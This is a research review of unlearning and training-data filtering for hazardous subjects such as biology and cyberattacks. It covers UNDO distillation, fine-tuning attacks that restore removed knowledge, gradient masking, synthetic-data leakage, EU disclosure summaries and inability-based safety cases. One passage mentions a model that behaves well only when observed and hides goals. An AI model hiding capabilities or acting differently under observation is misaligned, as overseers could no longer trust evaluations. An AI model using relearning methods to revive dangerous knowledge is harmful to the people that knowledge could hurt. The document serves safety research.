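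Most of the experiments used β = 0.1, so at α = 0.8 each weight kept a fifth of its old value and received noise at 8% of normal strength. Changing β, which scales only the noise, had much less effect than changing α, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Shrinking alone destroys no information, since multiplying every weight by the same number would reverse it. In that case, any removal must happen during the distillation that follows, when the damaged network rebuilds its abilities from the teacher's outputs.

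### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a model of about two billion parameters that other people had trained. They used MaxEnt or RMU to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology or cyberattacks, and measured the effect with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They then set α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. Because distillation started from these scaled-down weights, the experiment did not test a fresh student.

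More damage would have ruined the model. The table shows its score after damage and distillation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 0.25.

| α | Share of each old weight kept | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 100% | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.25 |

At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on Korean and arithmetic, the model's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train Gemma-2-2B. They expect a developer with more compute and the original pretraining data to recover much more of the lost ability, which is reasonable but untested.

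UNDO made the model relearn hazardous knowledge more slowly in all four combinations of subject and unlearning method. The attacks varied the learning rate, the length of the training passages and the format of the questions, and some also perturbed the weights before fine-tuning. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other robust unlearning methods achieved a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to relearning, so UNDO did not have the clear advantage it had in the small models.

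About 29% of the distillation text came from public collections written by Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen models, whose developers had not excluded the same subjects. Lee and colleagues trained the student on the unlearned teacher's probabilities for this text. A mixed loss that added ordinary next-token training would also have trained the student to imitate those other models.

### The claim that hidden traits need shared weights

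Bruce Lee, the lead author, later gave his personal interpretation of the results in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an essay for AI safety researchers. He argues that training produces weights that support many behaviours at once, so a capability is not a separate, removable part of the network. Removing one behaviour means rebuilding the structure it shares with others. He expects this to take more resources as more of the structure has to change, and suspects that no method will make unlearning robust with few resources. On this view, unlearning has to damage the model, though the damage does not guarantee that the capability is removed.

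The essay uses subliminal learning to partly explain why fresh students succeed. Lee writes that a teacher passes on hidden traits only if the student has the same initial weights. He speculates that distillation might for the same reason remove hidden goals from a model that behaves well only when observed, but none of the experiments tested this.

Preferences can pass from teacher to student even when the models do not share initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed in both directions between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which cannot share initial weights because their layers differ in number and width. The effects were usually weak, and some pairs of models show none. When Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked dogs, the share of the student's answers that named dogs fell from 10.1% to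 5.2%. Preferences for cats and tigers did not pass either.

The one-step mathematics also supports only a weaker claim than Lee's, because with different starting weights transfer is no longer guaranteed but isn't ruled out. Another reason for caution is that *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the outputs of unlearned image classifiers can still leak what the classifiers had supposedly forgotten.

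Lee's practical advice does not depend on the strict version of the claim. Even if hidden traits sometimes pass between different models, fresh students could have relearned slowly because the teacher's predictions on the distillation data contained very little information about the excluded subject. In that case, random starting weights are only part of the protection, and a developer would also need to check what the teacher's outputs contain.

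### Whether robust unlearning can be cheap

Other researchers have looked for methods that resist relearning without training a new student. A result in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) contradicts Lee's view that damage is necessary. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack. They divided each run at the point where the model's error on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The attack usually reversed the unlearning done after this point, but the unlearning done before it persisted. They argue that the attack works by repairing general disruption, so it fails against unlearning that causes none.

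Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the fragility through the directions in which a model's internal activations vary. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while a long tail of *minor components* reflects details of particular texts. Xiao and colleagues found that standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change in them. In a simplified model, the share of the change that an attack reverses along component k is

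1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the component's variance, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. An attack that reverses 90% of the change in one component would reverse only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore developed *minor component unlearning* (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's attack, which fine-tunes the model on some of the unlearned facts and tests it on others. The next table gives some of the results. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that changes the outputs of the network's feed-forward layers, and CIR removes dominant components from each weight update.

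| Subject | Method | MMLU (%) | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| Cyberattacks | RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Cyberattacks | MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Cyberattacks | MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Cyberattacks | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
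| Biology | RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The attack restored nearly all of the RMU model's knowledge of cyberattacks, even though unlearning had lowered its MMLU score by 12 points. The model treated with all three techniques stayed near chance and lost less than one point on MMLU. MCU also reduced relearning in Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. These results are strong evidence against the idea that unlearning with little compute can only hide a capability.

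They mostly fit Sondej and Yang's account, but disruption evidently does not always make unlearning reversible. When Xiao and colleagues combined RMU with CIR and MCU to unlearn the dates of historical events, the model's error on Wikipedia text rose by about 10%, yet the attack raised its accuracy on the dates by only two points.

None of this fully refutes Lee, because the tests differ. Xiao and colleagues had no oracle for comparison. By their formula, a longer attack would reverse more of the change, although they argue that it could never reliably restore the minor components. Deeb and Roger warned that some methods resist relearning by making fine-tuning difficult while the facts remain in the weights. Lee's attack on the small models used ten learning rates and millions of tokens. A method that uses little compute would have to withstand an attack of that strength, and do about as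 well as an oracle, before it could count as removal.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which does include an oracle, reports that several unlearning methods become more resistant with an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of as separate entries. The best version stayed close to the oracle throughout a relearning attack, but the attacker had only a tenth of the forgotten data.

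### Which weights change

UNDO damages every part of the network equally, which may be wasteful. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned models by how far their weights had moved and by which weights had moved. They scored a change highly if it affected weights more active on the text to forget than on the text to retain. Across 30 unlearned models, this score correlated at −0.78 with how much knowledge returned after an attack, compared with −0.36 for distance alone. When they excluded models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Distance alone can mislead because random noise can move a model far from its original weights just by ruining it.

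Their explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes a weight whose input is inactive on the fine-tuning text. If a weight matters only for the excluded subject, a change to it therefore survives training on other subjects. The protection is weaker if the attacker has text on the excluded subject, because that text makes the input active again.

Chen and colleagues used this idea to choose which weights to set to zero. In their largest test, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this pruning lowered the score on questions about cyberattacks from 58.3% to 42.9%, and the score was 41.7% after fine-tuning. The score of a version unlearned with RMU rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after the same fine-tuning. But pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and 41.7% is far above guessing, so the pruned model may still have had much of the knowledge. The fine-tuning text also contained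 nothing about cyberattacks, so the experiment didn't test whether relevant text would restore the score.

Adding noise mainly to the weights most important for the excluded subject might reduce the compute UNDO needs, but Chen and colleagues did not combine their method with distillation. UNDO also damages the whole model deliberately and then repairs it through distillation, which their comparison does not measure.

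A successor that inherits an unlearned model's weights may regain the removed capability when it is trained on unrelated text, even if nobody attacks it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods such as GradDiff generally withstand fine-tuning on the forgotten subject better than RMU does, but that RMU can hold up better when the fine-tuning covers other subjects. A developer who chooses an unlearning method for its resistance to deliberate attack may therefore choose one that ordinary further training undoes.

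### Fresh students at larger scale

The newer relearning tests used models of up to 14 billion parameters, but all of them tested the unlearned model itself, not a fresh student trained on its outputs. Good results from an unlearning method on an 8-billion-parameter model therefore do not show what such a student would learn. The largest fresh student that Lee and colleagues trained had 300 million parameters, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Unlearn-and-Distill with a larger one. Korean and simple arithmetic are also much easier to separate from other subjects than virology is.

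A larger experiment would be expensive, but it could reuse O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, since the filtered ones resist relearning. A researcher could apply unlearning to one of the unfiltered models, distil it into a randomly initialised student on the full corpus, and attack the student and a filtered model in the same way. If the student relearned the subject no faster than the filtered model, the small-scale result would hold for a subject that developers actually want to exclude. Repeating the comparison with some next-token training mixed into the distillation would show how much ordinary text a developer can add before the subject comes back.

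## Filtered training corpora and synthetic text

A model trained on filtered text has little knowledge of the excluded subject for later training to revive, but a filter removes only the text it detects. Developers often add synthetic text to a filtered corpus, and this text may reintroduce the subject if the model that generated it was trained on that subject.

### What filtering achieves without a teacher

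O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of web, academic and instructional text. Their strong filter discarded every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage and 9.36% from the second. A weaker filter did the same in the first stage but readmitted documents that a classifier judged harmless in the second, so it removed only 4.96% of documents from that stage.

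O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Many of these are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In another version of the test, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

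| Training data | Options visible (%) | Options hidden (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were visible. General biology knowledge and skill at eliminating wrong answers could explain some of that. The unfiltered model was fairly weak. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 64.63% with the options visible, so a filter for a commercial model would have to keep out more knowledge.

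O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subject by fine-tuning them on the papers behind the blocklist. After up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still scored below the original unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes harmful material.

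O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering provides resistance, but they do not expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good training text. They hope filtering will be enough against attackers who have little such text. This text is expensive to collect, and building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. A developer who trains a successor on an unfiltered teacher's outputs could accidentally supply the kind of text that an attacker would struggle to obtain.

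The filtered models could also use excluded knowledge that someone put in the prompt. On 1,000 new questions, they scored close to chance unaided but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Developers often produce synthetic text by having a model rewrite existing documents. A filtered model could presumably rewrite a paper on the excluded subject without having learned the subject in training, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test this. A developer using a filtered model as the teacher would therefore need to filter its source documents too.

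Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data for smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the compute. Both methods were more effective on larger models.

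The figure of 7,000 probably relies on extending the trend beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. They increased model size and training text together, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000th of the compute corresponds to a model with about 21 million parameters, which is smaller than any in their main series. Still, other evidence supports the general conclusion, since the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

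Filtering had a smaller advantage in their relearning test. To match the unfiltered model's error on medical text, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model unlearned with RMU. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with circuit breaking and measured correct answers instead of prediction error.

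Filtering may also work better for removing knowledge than for removing dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted fine-tuning towards harmful compliance only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and worked examples in the prompt drew out harmful answers more easily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a style of response from many kinds of text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can target.

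### Excluded text without a label

All filters make mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this discarded more harmless text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests *selective gradient masking*, a method that relies less on accurate labels. It reserves a small part of the network for the excluded subject. Text labelled as excluded changes only the reserved weights, and the model must predict text labelled as safe with those weights switched off. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes what they store. The method tolerates missing labels because the model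 comes to use the reserved weights for the excluded subject, so unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too.

To measure how much knowledge still reached the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues defined

leakage = equivalent tokens / unlabelled excluded tokens

Leakage is the number of equivalent tokens divided by the number of unlabeled tokens on the excluded subject. Equivalent tokens are the amount of excluded text an ordinarily trained model would need to reach the same prediction error on that subject as the model with its reserved weights deleted. In one experiment, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the excluded subject. One-fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary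 model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%.

A model learns from text the filter missed as it does from any other text, so ordinary filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. When Shilov and colleagues left even a small share of the Spanish in the filtered corpus, the model's error on Spanish fell quickly. Under gradient masking, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. But the largest model was very small by current standards, and models can easily tell Spanish from English.

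The aim of a harder test was to keep biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, gradient masking kept out more biology than filtering did, but it slowed training on other subjects by about 5% or 6%. The gradient-masked model was no more resistant to relearning than a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Both needed about 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's error, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training.

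Gradient masking might also contain what a successor learns from a teacher model's unlabelled writing on an excluded subject, since the method does not depend on who wrote the text. Shilov and colleagues did not test this.

### How synthetic text could bring the subject back

Synthetic text might state the excluded knowledge directly. A teacher model asked to write a biology textbook could include facts that the developer had removed from the human-written part of the corpus. A model can almost certainly learn new facts from text that states them. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), models with one billion and four billion parameters correctly answered about 1% of questions about one collection of unfamiliar facts. After training on documents containing those facts, they answered 88.2% and 96.4% correctly. These were the original documents, not a teacher's synthetic versions.

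No published experiment appears to have trained a filtered model on an unfiltered model's accurate text and then measured its knowledge of the excluded subject. In the closest experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models harder to retrain by teaching them falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, rewrite the papers used to build the blocklist. One set of rewrites contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced most of the content with muddled school biology. They mixed these texts into the last stage of training.

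The false text slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the models' scores on the excluded subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Some true information may also have survived, because Claude had instructions to leave common knowledge unchanged in the subtler rewrites. A higher score after training on a teacher's text would therefore not prove that the student had learned the teacher's knowledge. A proper test would compare the student with a control student trained on similar text from a filtered teacher. A small gain would not be enough, because practice on unrelated multiple-choice questions alone raised scores on the excluded subject by about two points.

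A teacher might also paraphrase the knowledge in words that a filter misses, which is easiest when the filter looks for exact wording. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a 32-billion-token corpus of model-written textbooks. To keep test questions out, the researchers deleted books that shared a run of 13 words with a test. This removed 579 books, containing about 0.07% of the tokens. A book that gave the same answer in different words could have stayed in the corpus.

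*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares web text with versions rewritten by models. In the original text, 841 documents per billion tokens shared a run of ten words with a test, compared with an average of 735 in the rewrites. Rewriting may have removed some of the test material or only reworded it, and counting matches cannot distinguish the two.

A blocklist of technical terms should catch rewritten text more reliably, because a rewrite usually keeps the terms. O'Brien and colleagues' results support this. Their blocklist of 6,178 terms caught 98% of the test documents on the excluded subject. About two-thirds of those documents were a model's rewrites of papers as lectures, exams or articles, so the blocklist caught at least 97% of the rewrites even if every document it missed was one. But the rewrites came from the same collection of papers as the blocklist.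 A teacher explaining the subject to beginners might use fewer than two of the listed terms, and nobody appears to have tested how often such explanations would get through.

Synthetic text could also help a student model learn an excluded subject without mentioning it, by teaching related expertise that makes the subject easier to learn. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tested part of this idea with a seven-billion-parameter model. A filter removed nearly all text about the programming language Rust, leaving about 259,000 Rust tokens. The model's Rust code compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model.

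Both models then trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, which would have included about 1.1 million Rust tokens. The filtered model's rate rose to 37.4%, while the other model's was 41.1%. At three points during this training, the filtered model had trained on only 13% to 28% as many Rust tokens as the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy on Rust terms. It had presumably learned much of what it needed from other code and general text. Synthetic text on permitted subjects could prepare a model in the same way, but this is an inference, because the experiment did not use a teacher.

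Wei, Siegel and Henderson report a similar problem in a model of genetic sequences. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* shows that brief training on related material restored some of what the model's developers had filtered out, but cautions that its predictions are still too unreliable for easy misuse. Training open models on harmless-looking outputs from a stronger model has also made them more capable of harm.

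Model-written web pages are the least studied route. A developer who never trains on a teacher's outputs directly could still collect them in a web crawl, usually with no record of which model wrote them. The developer's filter would screen these pages like any others. The added risk depends on whether model-written pages explain the excluded subject more often than human-written pages do, or in wording the filter is more likely to miss. Neither seems to have been measured, so this route also remains an inference.

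A topic filter cannot stop a teacher model from passing on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, as happened in some experiments on subliminal learning.

### What ten million remaining tokens could teach

Suppose a developer adds one trillion synthetic tokens to a corpus, 0.1% of them on the excluded subject, and applies a filter that catches 99% of those:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10,000,000

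Ten million tokens on the subject remain. With a filter that catches 98%, 20 million would remain.

The remaining ten million are 0.001% of the synthetic text, but the true share may be higher. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a corpus filtered to contain only material for the first years of school. The rules were strict enough to discard much suitable text as well, yet a search for 126 terms from later years still found matches in 0.09% of the passages that were kept. That is 90 times the 0.001% share, although a passage can mention a term without teaching anything about it.

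The number of tokens needed to restore the capability varies widely across experiments with filtered models, so ten million may or may not be enough. The lowest figure is 100,000 tokens, from *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to make excluded medical knowledge harder to relearn. After training on that many tokens of medical papers, its largest filtered model matched an unfiltered model's prediction error on medical text.

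| Excluded subject | Tokens on the subject | Result for the filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1 million | Matched the unfiltered model's prediction error |
| Rust | About 1.1 million, in 500 million tokens of mixed text | Code compiled 37.4% of the time, up from 17.6% |
| Biology in Wikipedia | 85 million | Matched the unfiltered model's prediction error |
| Hazardous biology | About 300 million | Still scored below the unfiltered model |

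The Wikipedia figure is for Shilov and colleagues' weaker filter, which removed only the biology articles. Ten million tokens is 100 times the amount used in the medical experiment, but about a thirtieth of the amount that failed to restore hazardous biology.

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A model can reduce its prediction error on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning enough medicine to answer a question. The unfiltered model in *DETER* did not get the same extra training on medical papers, so matching its error may have been fairly easy. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the same kind of articles, so the filtered model would have gained less from learning their style.

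The content of the remaining tokens matters too. The papers used by O'Brien and colleagues average about 6,200 tokens, so ten million tokens could be 1,600 different papers or one introductory lesson rewritten thousands of times. Repetition can help a model remember a fact, and *ContinuousBench* found that models answered questions about news events more accurately when more documents covered them. But the rewritten lesson would contain far fewer facts than the papers. The text that the filter misses is probably not a random sample of the subject. It may be mostly passing mentions, or it may include plain explanations that avoid technical terms, which would be more useful to a student.

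Some models could also learn more than others from the same tokens. Larger models in *ContinuousBench* learned repeated facts more reliably, and the Rust experiment suggests that a model with related expertise needs less text on the excluded subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous capability from the few examples a filter misses.

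Finally, most relearning experiments train the model on a high concentration of text about the excluded subject. The Rust experiment came closer to ordinary training, but about one token in 450 was about Rust. In the example above, the ratio is one in 100,000. A model might learn less from text that sparse, but none of these experiments tested a ratio that low.

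## Developers' records and the argument that a successor lacks a capability

People outside a company can judge whether an excluded capability could have returned only if the company discloses which models were used to teach the successor, what those teachers had learned, and whether the successor inherited any weights. Several large developers now name some of the teachers, but they disclose much less about what the teachers had learned.

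### Teachers and synthetic data in published records

Distillation is common in well-known families of open models. Mansurov and colleagues cite 2025 reports in which developers describe using it to improve the smaller Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. DeepSeek distilled reasoning data from its R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models. Each of these smaller models combined one company's weights with outputs from another company's model, so anyone trying to show that it lacked a capability would need both companies' records.

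OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS, are harder to classify. European Union law requires developers to publish summaries of their training content. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, collects and grades these summaries. It lists GPT-OSS among 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab couldn't find one. A missing summary is not evidence that a model had no teacher.

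OpenAI and Google both name models that generated synthetic data for newer releases. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro has the same title and the same answers on synthetic data.

| Question | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Google on Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro |
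|---|---|---|
| Which released models wrote synthetic data? | Its own models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | The Gemini 3 family |
| Which other models did? | Specialised internal and third-party models | Possibly fine-tuned internal models and models that are not general-purpose |
| Is it a modified version of an earlier model? | No | No, but later models in each family are "based on" the first |
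| What did the developer filter for? | Quality, safety, personal information, copyright infringement and illegal content | Quality and safety, possibly including violent and pornographic content |
| Did the same filter apply to the teachers' training data? | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither company says in these summaries that it filtered out a dangerous subject such as weapons biology. "Safety" filtering could cover that subject or only abusive text. The summaries therefore don't show which capabilities either company tried to keep out of the student model, or whether the teacher models lacked them.

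OpenAI built GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, so it may well have used similar filters for them. This inference does not extend to the third-party models, because OpenAI presumably did not choose their training data.

Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly on synthetic data from other models. In its evaluation notes, the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* criticises Anthropic for not listing the models that generated the synthetic data for an earlier release. Outsiders need those names to check what the models had learned.

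The Beam report comes closer to connecting a student's data filter with a teacher, because Beam's safety teacher started from a checkpoint trained on the filtered data. However, that filter was not designed for subjects such as virology.

Training on user conversations may add teacher models that nobody lists. Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps, and OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. These conversations contain the model's answers as well as the user's questions, and users sometimes paste in text from other companies' models. Neither company explains in its summary whether it removes such text before training.

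### What the EU template asks

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to publish a summary that covers every stage of training. The rules apply to models that entered the EU market from 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

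The Commission asks whether the developer, or someone working for it, created synthetic data to train the model directly on another model's outputs, including through distillation or reinforcement learning from AI feedback. If the other model is on the market, the developer must name it and link to its summary where one is available. If the other model is unreleased, the developer must describe that model's training data in general terms, provided it knows what the data was. It must do so only as far as parties such as copyright holders need the information, or as far as omitting it might let the developer evade other questions.

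These questions serve copyright, data protection and fair competition. The Commission does not ask whether anyone filtered a dangerous subject out of the teacher model's or the student model's training data. Its question about removing content covers only illegal material, so it does not cover most writing about virology, which is legal.

Developers can also leave some synthetic datasets unnamed. They report publicly available synthetic datasets along with other public datasets, and must name only those that exceed 3% of the public data of the same type. A developer that used ten trillion tokens of public text need not name a 290-billion-token dataset written by an unfiltered model. It would have to describe its smaller datasets in general terms, but it would not have to say which model wrote them.

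Developers do not have to count data as synthetic when they use AI to "clean or enrich" it. The Commission's examples are depth maps and descriptions of images, so it is unclear whether rewriting a web page counts as cleaning it. Developers also do not have to disclose how much synthetic text they used, only a broad size range for all text combined.

A reader can trace the named teachers back only a short way. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 without specifying a version, and the AI Accountability Lab has found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Terra or Sol. Google names the Gemini 3 family as the source of synthetic data for both Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which belongs to that family. Its Gemini 3 Pro summary also covers later models, so earlier members of the family may have taught later ones, but Google does not say which model taught the first.

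Compliance has improved since the start of 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five documents to assess in January, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not labelled as a summary under the law. The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It gave those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a C or C+ for transparency.

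A developer can earn full marks for transparency without disclosing its teachers' filters, because the Commission does not ask about them. Blankvoort and colleagues checked each summary against 242 criteria drawn from the Commission's template. Three of the five summaries scored 100% for transparency on synthetic and other data, while SmolLM3 scored 60% and Phi-4 about 9%.

### From the predecessor to the successor

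A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches one built on an inability argument. In it, developers split the claim into several capability limits, called red lines, and give evidence that the model does not cross them.

*Safety Cases* describes how developers could gather that evidence. A red team, a group that thinks like attackers, first identifies ways to cause harm. It then designs *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause the harm either. The developers fine-tune the model to do these tasks and show that it still fails. They must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities and that real attackers would not find much better strategies.

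This evidence comes from the model itself. A developer might hope to avoid repeating the work for a successor by arguing that the predecessor lacked the capability, so the successor lacks it too. The inference needs all of these premises:

1. The predecessor lacked the capability and did not merely hide it.
2. The successor inherited no weights from a model that had the capability.
3. Every teacher lacked the capability or did not express it in its outputs.
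4. The successor's new training data excluded the subject.
5. Later training did not rebuild the capability.

If a developer is 90% confident in each of the argument's five premises, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It could be as low as 50% if no two premises can fail together, or as high as 90% if they always fail together.

If the successor starts from random weights and the predecessor is not one of its teachers, nothing passes directly from one to the other. The predecessor's inability shows that a filter worked on one corpus, but it is weak evidence that a successor trained on different material also lacks the capability.

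### The evidence each premise needs

The best evidence that the predecessor lacks a capability is a relearning test that compares it with an oracle model, using several learning rates and question formats. A record of refusals is not enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates arguments that controls restrain a capable system from "intrinsic" arguments, such as the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it. It gives refusal training as an example of an intrinsic limit, but refusal training fits better with the controls because it suppresses a capability that fine-tuning can often restore.

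The main objection is that a relearning test can miss a hidden capability. A developer could check the test by hiding a harmless skill in a copy of the model and seeing whether the same fine-tuning recovers it. Failing to recover the skill would discredit the test, but recovering it would show only that the test works for that skill when hidden in that way.

A training log could show that a successor did not start with weights from a model that had the capability, by recording that every weight started from a random value. The log would need to cover any reused parts, such as an image encoder or layers copied from a smaller model. Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching experiment showed that good test scores cannot replace this record.

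OpenAI's public statements give this premise some support. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, and it says the same about one of Astra's teachers in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Google describes later Gemini models as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, which could mean inherited weights, distillation or both. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic answers "Not applicable" to the question about earlier models for Claude Opus 5.

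These answers are weaker evidence than a log because the Commission asks only about modifications of models already on the EU market. A developer could build a successor from an unreleased checkpoint without having to name the checkpoint. Outsiders could compare the weights of two open models for signs of shared ancestry, but not of closed ones.

To show that the teachers lacked the capability, and didn't just fail to express it, a developer would need to apply the same relearning test to every teacher, including third-party models and any model that only rewrote text. Filtering the student's corpus doesn't show what a teacher learned elsewhere.

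It is harder to show that a capable teacher did not express what it knew. Searching its text would miss information in its probabilities, and students in the test-answer experiments gained knowledge from material on other subjects. A controlled comparison would be more convincing. The developer could train one student on the capable teacher's outputs and another on those of a similar teacher without the capability, using the same prompts, then compare how quickly the two relearn the subject. A small comparison could still miss transfer that appears only with far more data, as the hidden French rule did.

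If the teacher already knows the subject, a developer could use Unlearn-and-Distill to satisfy this premise. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway to reduce running costs, as Lee points out in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, so the added cost would be fairly small. The method is promising, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on small models.

**Exclusion from the new data.** A developer can estimate how much the filter missed by having experts read a random sample of what remains. This works well for common subjects and badly for rare ones. If experts find nothing in n documents, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about

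3/n

If experts read 30,000 documents and find nothing on the excluded subject, the limit on its share of the corpus is 0.01%. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, that would still allow about 100 million tokens on the subject, if the documents are of similar length. To lower the limit to ten million tokens, experts would have to read 300,000 documents and find nothing. Targeted searches could find more of the missed text with less reading, but only if the searchers know what to look for.

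A filter that worked on an earlier corpus may not work as well on a new one. OpenAI trained Astra on data from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before it released the model. New pages may describe a subject in new terms, and models may have written a larger share of them. A developer would need to test the filter on this material separately.

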